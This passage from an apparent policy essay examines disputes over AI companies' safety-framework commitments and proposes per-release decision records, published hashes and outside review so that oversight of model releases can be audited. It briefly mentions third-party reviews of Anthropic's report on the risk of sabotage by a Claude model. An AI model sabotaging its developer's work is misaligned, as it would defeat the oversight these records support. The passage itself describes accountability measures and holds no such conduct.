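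The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later listed the case under "Evading the rules". It points to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". That phrase doesn't identify which safeguards OpenAI associated with the classification.

A similar argument followed in July over the framework's highest level, "Critical". Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought a model OpenAI was using internally had met the definition for cybersecurity. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development can continue. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Being unable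 to rule out critical capabilities is different from finding that a model has reached Critical, and a framework has to specify which finding triggers the safeguards.

### What a release record would hold

Developers could make these disputes narrower by keeping a decision record for each release:

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Framework | the digest and an archived copy, with any written interpretations in force |
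| Model | a digest of the weights, and the versions of the system prompt and safeguards |
| Evaluation results | the scores, raw outputs, test versions and settings |
| Thresholds | each clause, the finding, and how certain it had to be |
| Exceptions | each requirement not met, with the reason, approver and expiry date |
| Signatories | who decided, in what role and when, and any recorded dissent |

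The decision record should include the interpretations of the framework alongside the framework itself because they can determine the result, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It should also include a digest of the model's weights, since the model's name may change or be secret. Anthropic's August report, for example, refers to one model only as "Model 2". If Anthropic later released it under another name, matching digests would show that the earlier assessment covered the same weights, but not that the safeguards were the same.

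A company may first use a model internally, then offer it to selected customers and finally release it to everyone. Each stage needs its own record, because the safeguards and the people with access can differ.

With such a record, an auditor could hash the framework, recompute the scores from the raw outputs, check that each threshold has a finding, and check the signatures. For example, if an Anthropic release had relied heavily on the argument about rivals' models, the record should include the approvals of the board and the Trust. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures, and records like this would make that review easier.

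She couldn't replay the final judgement, but she could ask other experts for a second opinion on the same material, as Anthropic did with METR.

Reviewers also need to identify exactly which documents they reviewed. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It expected the public version to resemble the March version in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording". If METR had published a cryptographic digest of each version, anyone who later had access to the files could have matched each opinion to the version it addressed.

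### Secrecy and a published digest

The framework's digest, the version number and the date of a decision reveal almost nothing that a competitor or attacker could use. Evaluation results are harder to publish. Test questions about making weapons could help someone build one, and a model trained on the questions may do well without having the ability they test.

Protecting commercial secrets can also conflict with public scrutiny. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since evidence of how AI speeds up a company's research may also show rivals how to do it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's conclusions.

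A company's right to veto a review matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not veto it and made no redactions.

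A developer can keep a release record confidential and still publish a digest of it on the day of the decision. It should add a long random number to the record before hashing, as with a commitment to a secret policy, and register the digest in an outside log. If the model causes harm a year later, investigators could detect whether the company had given them a more flattering version of the record. The developer could also hash the record's sections as a Merkle tree, which would let it disclose one section, such as the list of signatories, and prove that it came from the original record.

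The digest doesn't show that the record is true or complete, and a developer could publish the digest but refuse to disclose the record. Regulators or courts would need the power to demand the record, and someone independent would need to check it while the evidence was fresh. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

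Anthropic's policy requires it to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. If the company published a digest of the report and gave those employees the random number used to compute it, any of them could check that the copy they had read was the one the company had committed to. The company would then risk exposure by any of them if it showed a regulator a different version.
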